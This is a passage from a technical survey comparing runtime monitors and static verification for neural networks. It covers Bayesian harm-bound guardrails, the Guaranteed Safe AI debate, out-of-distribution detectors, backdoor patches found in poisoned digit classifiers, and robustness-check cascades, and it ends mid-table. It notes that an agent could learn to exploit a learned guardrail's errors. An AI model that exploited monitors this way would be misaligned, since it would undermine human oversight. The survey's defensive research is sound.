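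The estimate is difficult because several theories about the world may fit the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare these theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. A Bayesian calculation gives each theory a posterior weight, its probability given the data so far. Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm under the theory |
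|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% |
| B | 0.3 | 5% |
| C | 0.1 | 60% |

The weighted average is 8.1%, so a guardrail that rejects actions above 10% would allow this one. If C is true, though, the action causes harm 60% of the time. Using the highest figure in the table instead would be safe but impractical, since someone can always invent a far-fetched theory under which an action is disastrous.

The proposed compromise sets the limit at the highest figure among the plausible theories. To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. With α = 0.2, theory B stays (0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9) and C drops out (0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1), so the limit is 5% and the action goes ahead. With α = 0.05, C also stays, so the limit is 60% and the guardrail rejects the action.

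The theorem gives the condition under which the limit can be trusted. Let p be the weight that the true theory had before any data came in, and let δ be the risk of error that the engineer accepts. If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory i) among the theories kept,

for every action at every step. The data need not be independent, but the true theory has to be on the list from the start.

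The guarantee makes the guardrail cautious. The experiment that tests the idea is a small game in which an agent picks among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action earns a reward, but a reward above a certain size causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 theories with equal starting weights, so an engineer who wants the limit to hold with 95% probability needs α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. An α that small keeps almost every theory that the data have not practically ruled out. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain weighted average, which carries no guarantee.

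Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list six open problems, including how to limit overcaution, compute the posterior weights, and search for the most cautious plausible theory while the system waits. They suggest training a neural network to make these estimates quickly, but the agent that proposes the actions might then learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

Later work concentrates on the estimator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, as a guardrail that can block another AI's actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that compares the predicted harm of releasing an answer with that of withholding it. If the difference is above a threshold, the system gives no answer, which can trigger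 a fallback. Their main theorem is that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in the coordinated way that a serious disaster would require. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, misuse by people, or queries designed to fool the predictor. One essential step, turning raw text into a record of who claimed what, so far exists only as a list of requirements.

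Like the braking guard, the proposed predictor shifts the work of assurance from the network to the checker. But the predictor is a large learned system, whereas the guard is one line of logic.

### Whether proof is really out of reach

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that model weights are intractable to reason about and that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. That is still true in late 2026, since the GPT-2 results are for much smaller models.

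By 2026, tools entered in verification competitions could handle some networks with thousands or millions of neurons, as long as few inputs varied or the input set was narrow. Dong and colleagues had given networks of that size as examples of what verifiers couldn't handle. A network's size alone is therefore not enough reason to move a check to runtime. The engineer needs to know whether a verifier can settle the particular property on the particular input set, and can often find out with a few hours of computing.

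A better reason to move the check to runtime is that a guard can make a property true of the whole system even when it is false of the network alone. The guard does this by overriding the network wherever it would violate the property, as it does for the braking car. A verifier can only report that the property is false, however much verifiers improve.

### Whether a monitor can check each case

The braking guard can check its property exactly, since the property depends only on distance, speed and the brake. A monitor can't check local robustness or accurate perception as directly. The hardest property to check may be one from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), whether a chatbot's answer misinforms people. A monitor can only estimate this, because it depends on who reads the answer, where they repost it and what context they leave out, all of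 which happens after the check.

Engineers can sometimes change the system to make an exact check possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track instead of a shared road. The bus then doesn't need sophisticated learned perception, and a conventional guard can check its position and speed. The designers give up some of what the network could do to get a property that a simple component can enforce.

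### What the check costs as the network grows

The braking guard makes a few comparisons, and the airspace guard compares a position with a boundary. Neither needs more computation if the network doubles in size. Other checks, such as proving robustness around a live input, need more computation as the network grows. The gate that Dong and colleagues use goes through a list of repaired regions, so its computation grows with the number of repairs.

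When a guardrail has to judge harm, the difficulty of the judgement matters more than the size of the network. To tell whether a proposed experiment is dangerous, the guardrail needs about as much knowledge of the relevant biology as the system that proposed it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a guardrail would need similar capabilities to the AI it oversees and would probably cost about as much to run. Runtime checks are therefore inexpensive to run when the specification is simple and its quantities are easy to measure, which is a much narrower claim than that runtime checks don't depend on network size.

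### Whether there is a safe response

A train can stop on the track when it fails, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause an accident. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its guard needs a second controller that can fly it. Emergency braking, the usual fallback for cars, covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

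A crude fallback also affects normal driving. The main system has to reject a safe manoeuvre that would set off the emergency brake and choose a worse one. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to design the network and its guard together. They also warn that checks and remedies add complexity and can introduce new failures.

In the game with explosions, rejecting every action simply ended the episode. Few real systems have a fallback with such minor consequences. If a monitoring system can only refuse, an engineer should consider what happens to the people who needed an answer.

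### How the number of uses changes the comparison

The size of the network and the number of times people use it pull in different directions. Suppose a proof takes P seconds of computing, a runtime check takes c seconds per use, and people use the network n times. The two methods cost the same when

n = P / c.

If the proof takes 21,600 seconds (six hours) and the check takes one millisecond, the check will have used as much computing time as the proof after 21.6 million uses. A car that processes ten camera frames a second reaches that number after 25 days of continuous driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars reaches it in 36 minutes. Every later frame adds a millisecond to the check's total and nothing to the proof's, so heavy use favours static verification on computing time alone.

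The break-even point applies to one version of the network. Retraining the network requires a new proof, and moving it to different hardware may too, but a guard that doesn't look inside the network can stay the same. A single car makes about six million decisions a week at most, so with weekly updates it would never reach the break-even point for a six-hour proof. Some proposed agents would keep learning during use, so they would have no fixed version to verify. For these, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests treating verification as a continuous process that compares the agent's learned model with the real environment.

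The formula also assumes that the proof succeeds. Suppose the engineer gives a verifier six hours, and it has probability q of proving the property in that time. The attempt uses P units of computation whether or not it succeeds, but it removes the need for runtime checks only if it succeeds. It therefore saves computation on average when n is greater than P / (qc).

| Chance of a proof within six hours | Uses needed to repay the attempt |
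|---|---|
| 100% | 21.6 million |
| 50% | 43.2 million |
| 1% | 2.16 billion |
| 0% | No number is enough |

The last row applies to today's large language models and to any property that is false. In both cases there is no proof to compare with the runtime check, so heavy use can't make static verification the better choice.

Computing time will seldom decide the matter, since 21.6 million one-millisecond checks take only six hours. Errors matter more, because they also accumulate with use. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that if every action carries a 10% probability of harm, the probability of at least one disaster in 25 actions is about 93%. If a company wants a total risk below 1% over a million actions, the average risk per action has to be around one in 100 million, and a learned predictor would have to recognise probabilities that small. Errors don't accumulate this way with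 a proof, or with an exact check unless the equipment fails. Heavy use is therefore a bigger problem for learned checks, which are the kind people propose for the largest models.

Static verification is the better choice for a small network that has a few inputs and runs in many copies, such as one for collision avoidance. It is also better where there is no time to run a check, no fallback exists, or the harm is irreversible. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that letting failures happen and learning from them suits new technology with tolerable failures, but doesn't directly apply where harm is irreversible or existential. A guard can still help in these cases if it acts before the harm occurs, but someone has to establish in advance that the guard works.

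### Faults that appear only in use

A runtime check finds a fault only when the fault occurs, which for the braking network means on the road. Static verification can find the fault before deployment, but how much that matters depends on what the monitor does after detecting it. If the monitor only writes to a log, engineers learn of the fault through an accident. With the guard in place, the guard applies the brake when the fault occurs, and engineers find the override in the record the next day.

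Engineers can also get earlier warnings by checking something stricter than the property they care about. For example, if the critical property is that a car never hits a pedestrian, Bloomfield and Rushby describe also checking that it always keeps one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often breaks the one-metre rule, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety argument probably needs correcting. The industry calls such measures safety performance indicators. They also report a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect.

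A runtime monitor doesn't protect the first person to encounter a fault it can't detect. Static verification has the same limitation, since it can't find violations of a property that nobody specified.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Writing down the right property may be the hardest part of either method. The dispute over a family of proposals called Guaranteed Safe AI is largely about this difficulty. These proposals place three components between a powerful AI system and the world: a world model that predicts an output's consequences, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks the output against both. Bloomfield and Rushby call the idea "speculative".

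Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, but the danger lies in the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make its software fail. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect result would leave the other 80%. Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating an entire human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

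Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather put that effort directly into working out which threats matter and why they would or wouldn't happen.

An essay in defence of the proposals, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that a model can be reliable without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the temperature. Similarly, a verifier could check whether any of a virus's proteins can interact with the surface of a human cell in a way that lets the virus in. If none can, the virus can't infect people, and the verifier doesn't need to simulate a body to establish this. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as Bengio's bound accepts false alarms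 in exchange for safety. The essay concedes that the wider defence system it describes is beyond current capabilities.

In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that Dickson attacks stronger claims than the proposals make. One proposal, for example, is for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens. That property is far narrower than "can't produce anything harmful", and a machine could check each order against it.

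The criticism also applies to runtime verification, because a guard that blocks dangerous actions needs a specification of danger and usually a model of what an action will cause. A guard on a car, for instance, relies on the physics of braking. But a guard relies less on its model than a proof made before deployment does, because it can start from the measured state of the world and look only a short way ahead. It can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. The essay's example is a table-tennis robot whose simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate this is, but a monitor could detect when the real ball deviates from its simulated path and hand over to a backup controller.

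Dickson doubts the value of guarantees that cover only a short time. In reply, the essay describes a verifier that checks only whether the backup controller could still rescue the system after the next two steps. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 7.5 m/s² needs 15 m to stop. Two steps of a tenth of a second each add 3 m, so the network can keep control as long as a stationary obstacle is more than 18 m away, and nobody has to predict where it would steer a minute later. This assumes that the distance is accurate and the brakes work.

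The two sides are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. The defenders want a runtime monitor and a conservative fallback in addition to the proofs. Dickson expects cars and drones to generate and verify proofs about their approximate world models while they operate, and he thinks this will save lives. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to remain part of a portfolio of methods. For power grids and vehicles, they disagree mostly about how much to promise. They disagree less about chatbots, where natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally and even the defenders don't consider the approach promising.

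### Questions for choosing a method

An engineer with a particular property in mind can work through these questions in order.

1. **Can a computer evaluate the property?** "The car brakes within two steps" passes and "the answer does no harm" doesn't. If the property fails, the engineer has to replace it with a narrower one or accept an estimate, and neither method will give a guarantee about the original.
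2. **What does a verifier report after a few hours?** A proof may settle the matter for this version of the network and its hardware. A counterexample means that the network needs a repair or a guard. A timeout leaves the choice open, and a smaller input set is worth trying before giving up.
3. **Can the system measure everything in the property during use?** The measurements should not come from the network that the monitor is checking. If they do, a perception error can mislead both.
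4. **Does the verdict come early enough for a safe response?** The response has to work from every state in which the check might fail. If there is none, the engineer needs a proof, a different design or a narrower use.
5. **How many times will people use each version, and how much total risk is acceptable?** Dividing the acceptable risk by the number of uses gives the average risk allowed per use. If the monitor can't estimate probabilities that small, its verdicts can't support the safety claim by themselves.
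6. **Can someone prove that the guard and the fallback work?** If both are small conventional programs, this is usually the easiest proof in the whole system. If either one contains a neural network, the engineer has to start again at the first question for that network.

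## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A computer can check whether a car braked within two steps, but to check whether an image shows a pedestrian, it would need a specification of which combinations of pixel values count as one. Such a specification could replace the network, but nobody can write one that fits every image of a pedestrian and no others. Pedestrians wear raincoats, push bicycles and stand half hidden behind vans, at noon and at night.

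*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) points out that engineers build learned components from examples, not from a description of the required behaviour. Without such a description, a monitor has to compare each new input with reference data. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) calls the quantity that such a monitor checks a surrogate, because it stands in for a requirement that nobody can state precisely. The usual surrogate is similarity to the training data, which is reasonable because networks often get worse when conditions change. In one study the paper cites, networks that search medical images for polyps found significantly fewer after a change of clinic or lighting.

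Many of these monitors use the activations of the network's neurons instead of the pixels, because two photographs of the same car can differ in nearly every pixel and still activate many of the same neurons.

### Recording which neurons fire

A ReLU neuron is on when its output is above zero and off otherwise. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) build a monitor from these on-off states in five steps.

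1. After training, run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, write 1 for every neuron that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off, in a layer close to the output. This string is the image's activation pattern.
3. Store the patterns separately for each class.
4. Choose a distance γ and add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.
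5. During use, look up the new input's pattern in the set for the class that the network predicts, and raise a warning if it isn't there.

Suppose the layer has four neurons and the training images of one class produced only the patterns 1100 and 1101. With γ = 1, the monitor accepts 1110, which differs from 1100 only in the third position. It flags 0011, which differs from 1100 in four positions and from 1101 in three. In total, it accepts 8 of the 16 possible patterns. With γ = 2 it would accept 14, and with γ = 3 it would accept all 16 and never raise a warning.

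Real layers have dozens of neurons or more, so the sets of patterns become large. Cheng and colleagues store each set in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph in which a lookup follows one branch for each neuron. A lookup takes no more steps than there are monitored neurons, regardless of how many patterns the set contains or how large the rest of the network is. In this respect, the monitor meets the condition that the computation needed for a check need not grow with the network. The diagrams become impractical above about 200 neurons, so in a wider layer the monitor covers only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class. According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, a later team instead stored the patterns as plain arrays and compared them in parallel on a graphics processor.

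When the monitor reports that training produced no similar pattern, the report is always true. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes certification easier than with detectors that are themselves learned, whose warnings are only probably right. But a warning guarantees only that the pattern is new, and the network may still have classified the image correctly.

Their experiments show that the two are only loosely connected. The first network classified handwritten digits and got 1.19% of the validation images wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from that error rate and the two columns before them.

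| Distance γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network got wrong | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 1.6% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 0.4% | 84% |

Raising γ from 0 to 2 makes each warning about three times as likely to point to an error, but the monitor then misses 84% of the errors. A second network classified German traffic signs. Its monitor covered only the stop sign and checked a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 32.92% of the images, but the network had misclassified only about a tenth of those. With γ = 3, it flagged 4.58%, of which 54.54% were misclassified.

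These networks were small, and the figures are mainly of historical interest. The monitor can also be useful when individual warnings are wrong. If new patterns become frequent across a fleet of cars, the roads have probably changed since the engineers collected the training data, and the network may need an update.

### Boxes around neuron values

Unlike a monitor that stores on-off patterns, a box monitor accounts for how strongly each neuron fires. It records the smallest and largest value that each neuron took on the training data, sometimes adding a small margin, and flags an input if any neuron's value falls outside its range. Together, the ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. Two groups developed this idea independently around 2019.

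Cheng and colleagues explain in their tutorial that one of the groups wanted to make static verification easier. A verifier that starts from a camera image has to handle thousands of varying inputs, but one that starts from a box around the neuron values of a late layer only has to analyse the few layers after it. The verifier then proves that the output is safe as long as the values stay inside the box, and the monitor checks during use whether they do.

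The toy braking network is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose that in every recorded situation that called for braking, h₁ lay between 0.2 and 6 and h₂ was 0. Everywhere in this box, y = h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.2, so the car brakes. At 20 m and 10 m/s, where the network fails to brake, h₁ is 0. This is outside the box, so the monitor raises an alarm. The method combines a proof before deployment with a runtime check that takes little compute, and adding layers before the monitored one makes neither harder. But the proof covers only the computation from the monitored neurons onward. If a camera network responds to a pedestrian exactly as it responds to an empty road, the neurons stay within their usual ranges and the proof does not rule out the mistake.

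A single box can also contain a lot of empty space. Wu and colleagues give an example with two neurons, in which the network assigned six training inputs to class 1, four of them correctly. These four form two groups, so the monitor sorts them into clusters and then draws a box around each cluster.

| Box | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, first cluster | 0.078 to 0.222 | 0.062 to 0.162 |
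| Correct, second cluster | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| Misclassified | 0.289 to 0.389 | 0.281 to 0.381 |

One box around all four correct inputs would span 0.078 to 0.79 in one dimension and 0.062 to 0.71 in the other. It would contain both misclassified inputs, which the two smaller boxes exclude.

To measure how much space the clusters save, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into equal cells and count the cells that the small boxes touch. In another of their examples, with five points, two small boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells, or 28%. An engineer can use this figure to choose the number of clusters. Too few clusters leave empty space inside the boxes, while too many produce boxes around single training inputs, so that almost every new input is rejected.

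They also add boxes around misclassified inputs, which earlier monitors had ignored. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in a box for correctly classified inputs, returns "uncertain" if the input falls in both kinds of box, and rejects everything else. An input that produces 0.14 and 0.13 falls in the first cluster's box, so the monitor accepts it. One that produces 0.58 and 0.56 falls in no box, so the monitor rejects it. If many inputs are uncertain, either the boxes are too large or the network doesn't separate the classes well at that layer.

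In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a digit classifier and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors rarely flagged a correctly classified digit, but they accepted many inputs they should have rejected. Smaller boxes greatly reduced these wrong acceptances and, for most classes, eliminated uncertain verdicts. Wu and colleagues warn, however, that uncertain verdicts can disappear simply because each cluster has shrunk to one input.

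### Scores instead of yes or no

A pattern or box monitor either flags an input or accepts it, whereas many detectors from machine learning research output a score, and the engineer sets the alarm threshold.

The simplest score is the network's confidence. A classifier turns its raw outputs z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function, e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ, and the largest probability is the confidence. Cheng and colleagues ran digit classifiers on 10,000 pictures of clothing, for which confidence should have been low. About 4,000 pictures received a probability of at least 0.95 for some digit. Dividing the raw outputs by 3 before applying softmax made the probabilities less extreme, and requiring a confidence of at least 0.6 then filtered out a large part of the clothing.

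Softmax also discards information, since it depends only on the differences between the raw outputs. Outputs of 3 and 1 give a confidence of 88%, and so do 13 and 11. The energy score, −log Σⱼ e^zⱼ, distinguishes the two cases. It is −3.1 for the first and −13.1 for the second, and a high score suggests an unfamiliar input.

Other scores measure how far an input's neuron values are from those of the training data. A nearest-neighbour score stores the neuron values of the training inputs and measures the distance from a new input's values to the closest ones. It works for clusters of any shape, but the storage and search time grow with the training set. The Mahalanobis distance needs only an average for each class and a table of how the neurons vary together. If two neurons normally rise and fall together, it gives a high score to an input that activates only one of them, which a single box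 would accept. It works well only if the values roughly follow a bell curve.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) turns the box monitor into a score. One version counts how many neuron values fall outside each box of the predicted class and takes the lowest count. In the two-neuron example, the input at 0.58 and 0.56 is outside both ranges of both "correct" boxes, so its score is 2. Another version adds up how far the values fall outside the box. The input is outside the second cluster's box by 0.11 for one neuron and 0.05 for the other, which gives 0.16. If the network is unsure of the class, a third version averages the scores for all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

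In image networks, the same filter runs over every position of the image, so moving an object slightly changes many individual values. The score therefore uses three numbers per filter: the share of positions where it is active, its lowest value and its highest value. The number of boxes for each class is about the square root of its number of training images, so a class with 5,000 images gets around 70.

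The usual measure for comparing scores is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, "far" inputs include digits and textures, and "near" inputs are photographs of other kinds of objects. SCALE, in the last row, adjusts the network's activations before computing a score.

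| Score | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, far | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.7% | 88.0% | 85.2% | 76.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.0% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 71.1% |
| Bounding box (weighted count) | 94.5% | 90.7% | 95.1% | 78.6% |
| SCALE | 86.4% | 84.8% | 96.5% | 81.4% |

The bounding-box score clearly outperforms the nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet-1K, and it doesn't require storing the training data. SCALE does even better on that dataset but does worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that no method has yet performed best on every dataset and network.

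The AUROC makes near inputs look easier to detect than they are in practice. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of the near images for ImageNet-1K, the bounding-box score also flags 66% of familiar images, and SCALE flags 60%. Monitoring more layers doesn't solve this. On CIFAR-100, moving from the last hidden layer alone to a set that includes three convolutional layers raised the AUROC for far inputs from 83.5% to 90.0%, but lowered it for near inputs from 79.6% to 77.1%. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which near images share with the training data.

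### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

These results all measure whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs, but an engineer who monitors a pedestrian detector cares about wrong answers. The detector can be wrong on familiar inputs and right on unfamiliar ones.

A network can misclassify a familiar input. In the two-neuron example of Wu and colleagues, the network assigns the training input (0.3, 0.25) to class 1 although it belongs to class 2. This also happens with real images. A handwritten 4 with a closed top may activate the same neurons as an ordinary 9, and a monitor that searches the patterns stored for "9" will find a match. In the 2018 digit experiment, 84% of the misclassified images had patterns within distance 2 of a stored one.

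A network can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly. It would be of little use otherwise, because almost every image of the road is new in some way. A detector that has never seen a purple car may still recognise one by its wheels and windows.

Errors on familiar inputs may be especially hard to detect. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, applied existing scores to the ordinary mistakes of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy. Confidence reached an AUROC of 50.5% and the energy score 52.9%, hardly better than guessing. A new detector, trained on how activations change from layer to layer, averaged 79.0%, but its three training runs gave 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. The Mahalanobis distance got 32.7%, so reversing its ranking would have given a better result than any other existing score, which suggests a problem with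 the comparison. The paper is weak evidence about any particular score, but its distinction between unfamiliar inputs and errors is sound.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

A test that counts errors is more informative. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. An answer counted as correct only if the predicted rectangle and the true one shared at least 70% of their combined area. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

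They added three monitors. The first checked, from the aircraft's measured position and attitude, that the aircraft was inside the approach cone the engineers had designed the system for. The second computed four statistics of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected the image if any was extreme compared with the training images. The third was a box monitor on the network's last layer before the output, built from correct detections. Dario and colleagues give their results as shares of all images, which the table converts into error rates.

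| Monitor | Images rejected | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach cone | 20.5% | 20% | 77% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 19% | 80% |
| Box monitor | 10.6% | 8% | 80% |
| All three | 40.8% | 39% | 52% |

The monitor of image statistics rejected 19.1% of the images and caught 20.3% of the errors. Rejecting the same share at random would catch 19.1% on average, so the monitor is almost useless for predicting whether the network is wrong on an ordinary image. The approach-cone monitor does only slightly better by this measure, though an operator may still want to reject images from outside the cone because the system wasn't designed for them. The box monitor, the only one of the three that uses information from the network itself, caught about as many errors as each of the others while rejecting little more than half as many images.

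Dario and colleagues then damaged the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. At the lightest level of noise, the network still found the runway in 68% of the images, but the monitor of image statistics rejected nearly all of those correct answers. At medium defocus blur, it rejected every image, so it missed no errors but also rejected the 58% of images on which the network was right. Medium frosted-glass blur hardly changed the statistics, and the monitor missed 85% of the errors. The box monitor did badly on damaged images. At the strongest level of noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the box monitor missed 94% of those errors.

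These results support using both image statistics to catch severe damage and a box monitor to find errors on images that look normal. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because they are rare, but fog is common at some airports. In the heaviest simulated fog, the network was right 71% of the time, and the image-statistics monitor rejected 94% of those correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

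The experiment also shows a weakness in a common way of testing monitors. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest checking a correctness monitor by seeing whether it flags artificially altered data, which is much easier than measuring the network's accuracy on every input it might receive. The image-statistics monitor would easily pass that test for noise or strong blur, even though it was barely better than chance on unaltered images.

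### When detection cannot be learned

Better scores may narrow the gap, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that out-of-distribution detection isn't learnable in several scenarios. In learning theory, a task is learnable if, given enough training examples, the learner's error very probably comes as close as desired to the lowest error possible with the methods allowed. Out-of-distribution detection is difficult to learn because the training data contain only familiar inputs and give no information about the unfamiliar ones the detector must handle.

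Detection is impossible to learn, for example, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap and nobody knows how common the unfamiliar ones will be. Suppose half of familiar inputs are dark frames from tunnels, and half of unfamiliar inputs are identical dark frames from broken cameras. If 10% of the inputs during use are unfamiliar, nine in ten dark frames come from tunnels, and the best detector accepts dark frames. If 90% are unfamiliar, the proportions are reversed, and the best detector flags them. The training data are the same in both cases, so a learned detector treats dark frames the same way in both and performs much worse than the best detector in at least one, however much training data it has.

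Even without overlap, there may be no number of training examples that is always enough. Suppose the training images show obstacles at every distance up to 20 m except one narrow gap, and all unfamiliar inputs fall into that gap. A detector can find a gap of half a metre only if the training examples lie closer together than half a metre. For any fixed number of examples, the gap could be too narrow for the detector to find.

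This second obstacle is less serious, because for a gap of any given width, some number of examples is enough. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of examples must work for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. They show that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, and give algorithms for every case in which detection is learnable. Fang finds that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical scenarios.

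An engineer therefore has to assume something about unfamiliar inputs, for example that they will never look exactly like familiar ones, or that they will resemble a set of foggy and blurred images collected for testing. Test results hold only as far as the assumption does. Cheng and colleagues criticise their own demonstration for using only pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs, and call for more principled collection of data from outside the conditions a system is meant for.

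## Checking the network's answer to one input

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares an input with the training data, and an engineer can only infer from the result whether the network's answer is right. Other checks examine the answer itself to determine whether a small change to the input would change it, whether it violates a stated property, or whether it solves the problem. Where such a check is possible, its result can be a proof about that particular input.

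### From the test images to the next image

Before deployment, an engineer might prove that a classifier is locally robust at 10,000 test images. Each proof covers a small ball of inputs around one image, and the next image from the camera after deployment will almost certainly lie outside all of these balls.

Proving that the braking network's decision is robust at one input doesn't show whether it is robust at another. The network takes its inputs in tens of metres and tens of metres per second, so 20 m and 15 m/s is the point (2, 1.5), where y = 1. The nearest point at which the car doesn't brake is (2.2, 1.1), which is 0.45 away, so the decision is robust for ε = 0.3. At 20 m and 11 m/s, the nearest such point is only 0.09 away, so the decision there isn't robust for the same ε.

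Mangal and Pasareanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, conclude that only a check on the live input can guarantee protection from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network answer wrongly. Suppose an attacker has changed an image by at most ε, and a verifier proves that the network is robust at the changed image, meaning that it gives the same answer for every image within ε. The original is one of those images, so the attack did not change the network's answer.

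This guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct, because the network may also get the original input wrong. An attacker can also change the input by more than ε, to a point where the network gives the same wrong answer for all nearby inputs. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the size of the ball around the altered input in which the network provably gives the wrong answer.

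In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues describe a larger change. They trained digit classifiers on poisoned data and used a verifier to find 3 × 3 pixel patches that force the answer "7". In the networks where the verifier found such patches, they worked on about 95 to 97% of images. A network trained on clean data also had a patch, which turned 57.3% of images into a "2". Changing nine pixels from black to white moves the image a distance of 3 (the square root of 9), so a robustness proof for ε = 1 doesn't cover the change.

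### A cascade of three checkers

Liu and colleagues run a single verifier on each live input. Mangal and Pasareanu run up to three checks and stop at the first conclusive result.

1. **An over-approximate check** is a fast but incomplete verifier. If it passes, the network is robust near the input. If it fails, the bounds may simply have been too loose.
2. **An under-approximate check** attacks the network by searching for a nearby input with a different answer. If it finds one, the network isn't robust there. If it finds none, there may still be one.
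3. **An exact check** is a complete verifier, which can take very long.

Their first check uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change as the input moves. For the braking network, the output y changes by at most 2.83 per unit of distance. At the input (2, 1.5), y = 1, so y can't reach zero within a distance of 1/2.83 = 0.35. The nearest input where y reaches zero is actually 0.45 away, so the check fails for ε between 0.35 and 0.45 even though the decision is robust.

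| ε | Over-approximate | Under-approximate | Exact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | proof | not run | not run | robust |
| 0.4 | inconclusive | finds nothing | proof | robust |
| 0.5 | inconclusive | finds (2.2, 1.1) | not run | not robust |

In the last row, the car brakes correctly at 20 m and 15 m/s, and no specification requires it to brake at 22 m and 11 m/s. The check still raises an alarm because it detects that the network's answer could change for a nearby input.

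The order saves time because the first two checks are fast and each settles one kind of case. If the first check leaves a share q₁ of inputs open and the first two together leave a share q₂, the average time per input is

T = t₁ + q₁t₂ + q₂t₃,

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the times of the three checks. The exact check is affordable on average if q₂ is small.

Mangal and Pasareanu tested the cascade on a handwritten-digit classifier and on a network that uses sensors on the car and the driver to estimate how alert the driver is.

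| Network | ε | Proved by first check | Refuted by second | Settled by exact check | Unresolved |
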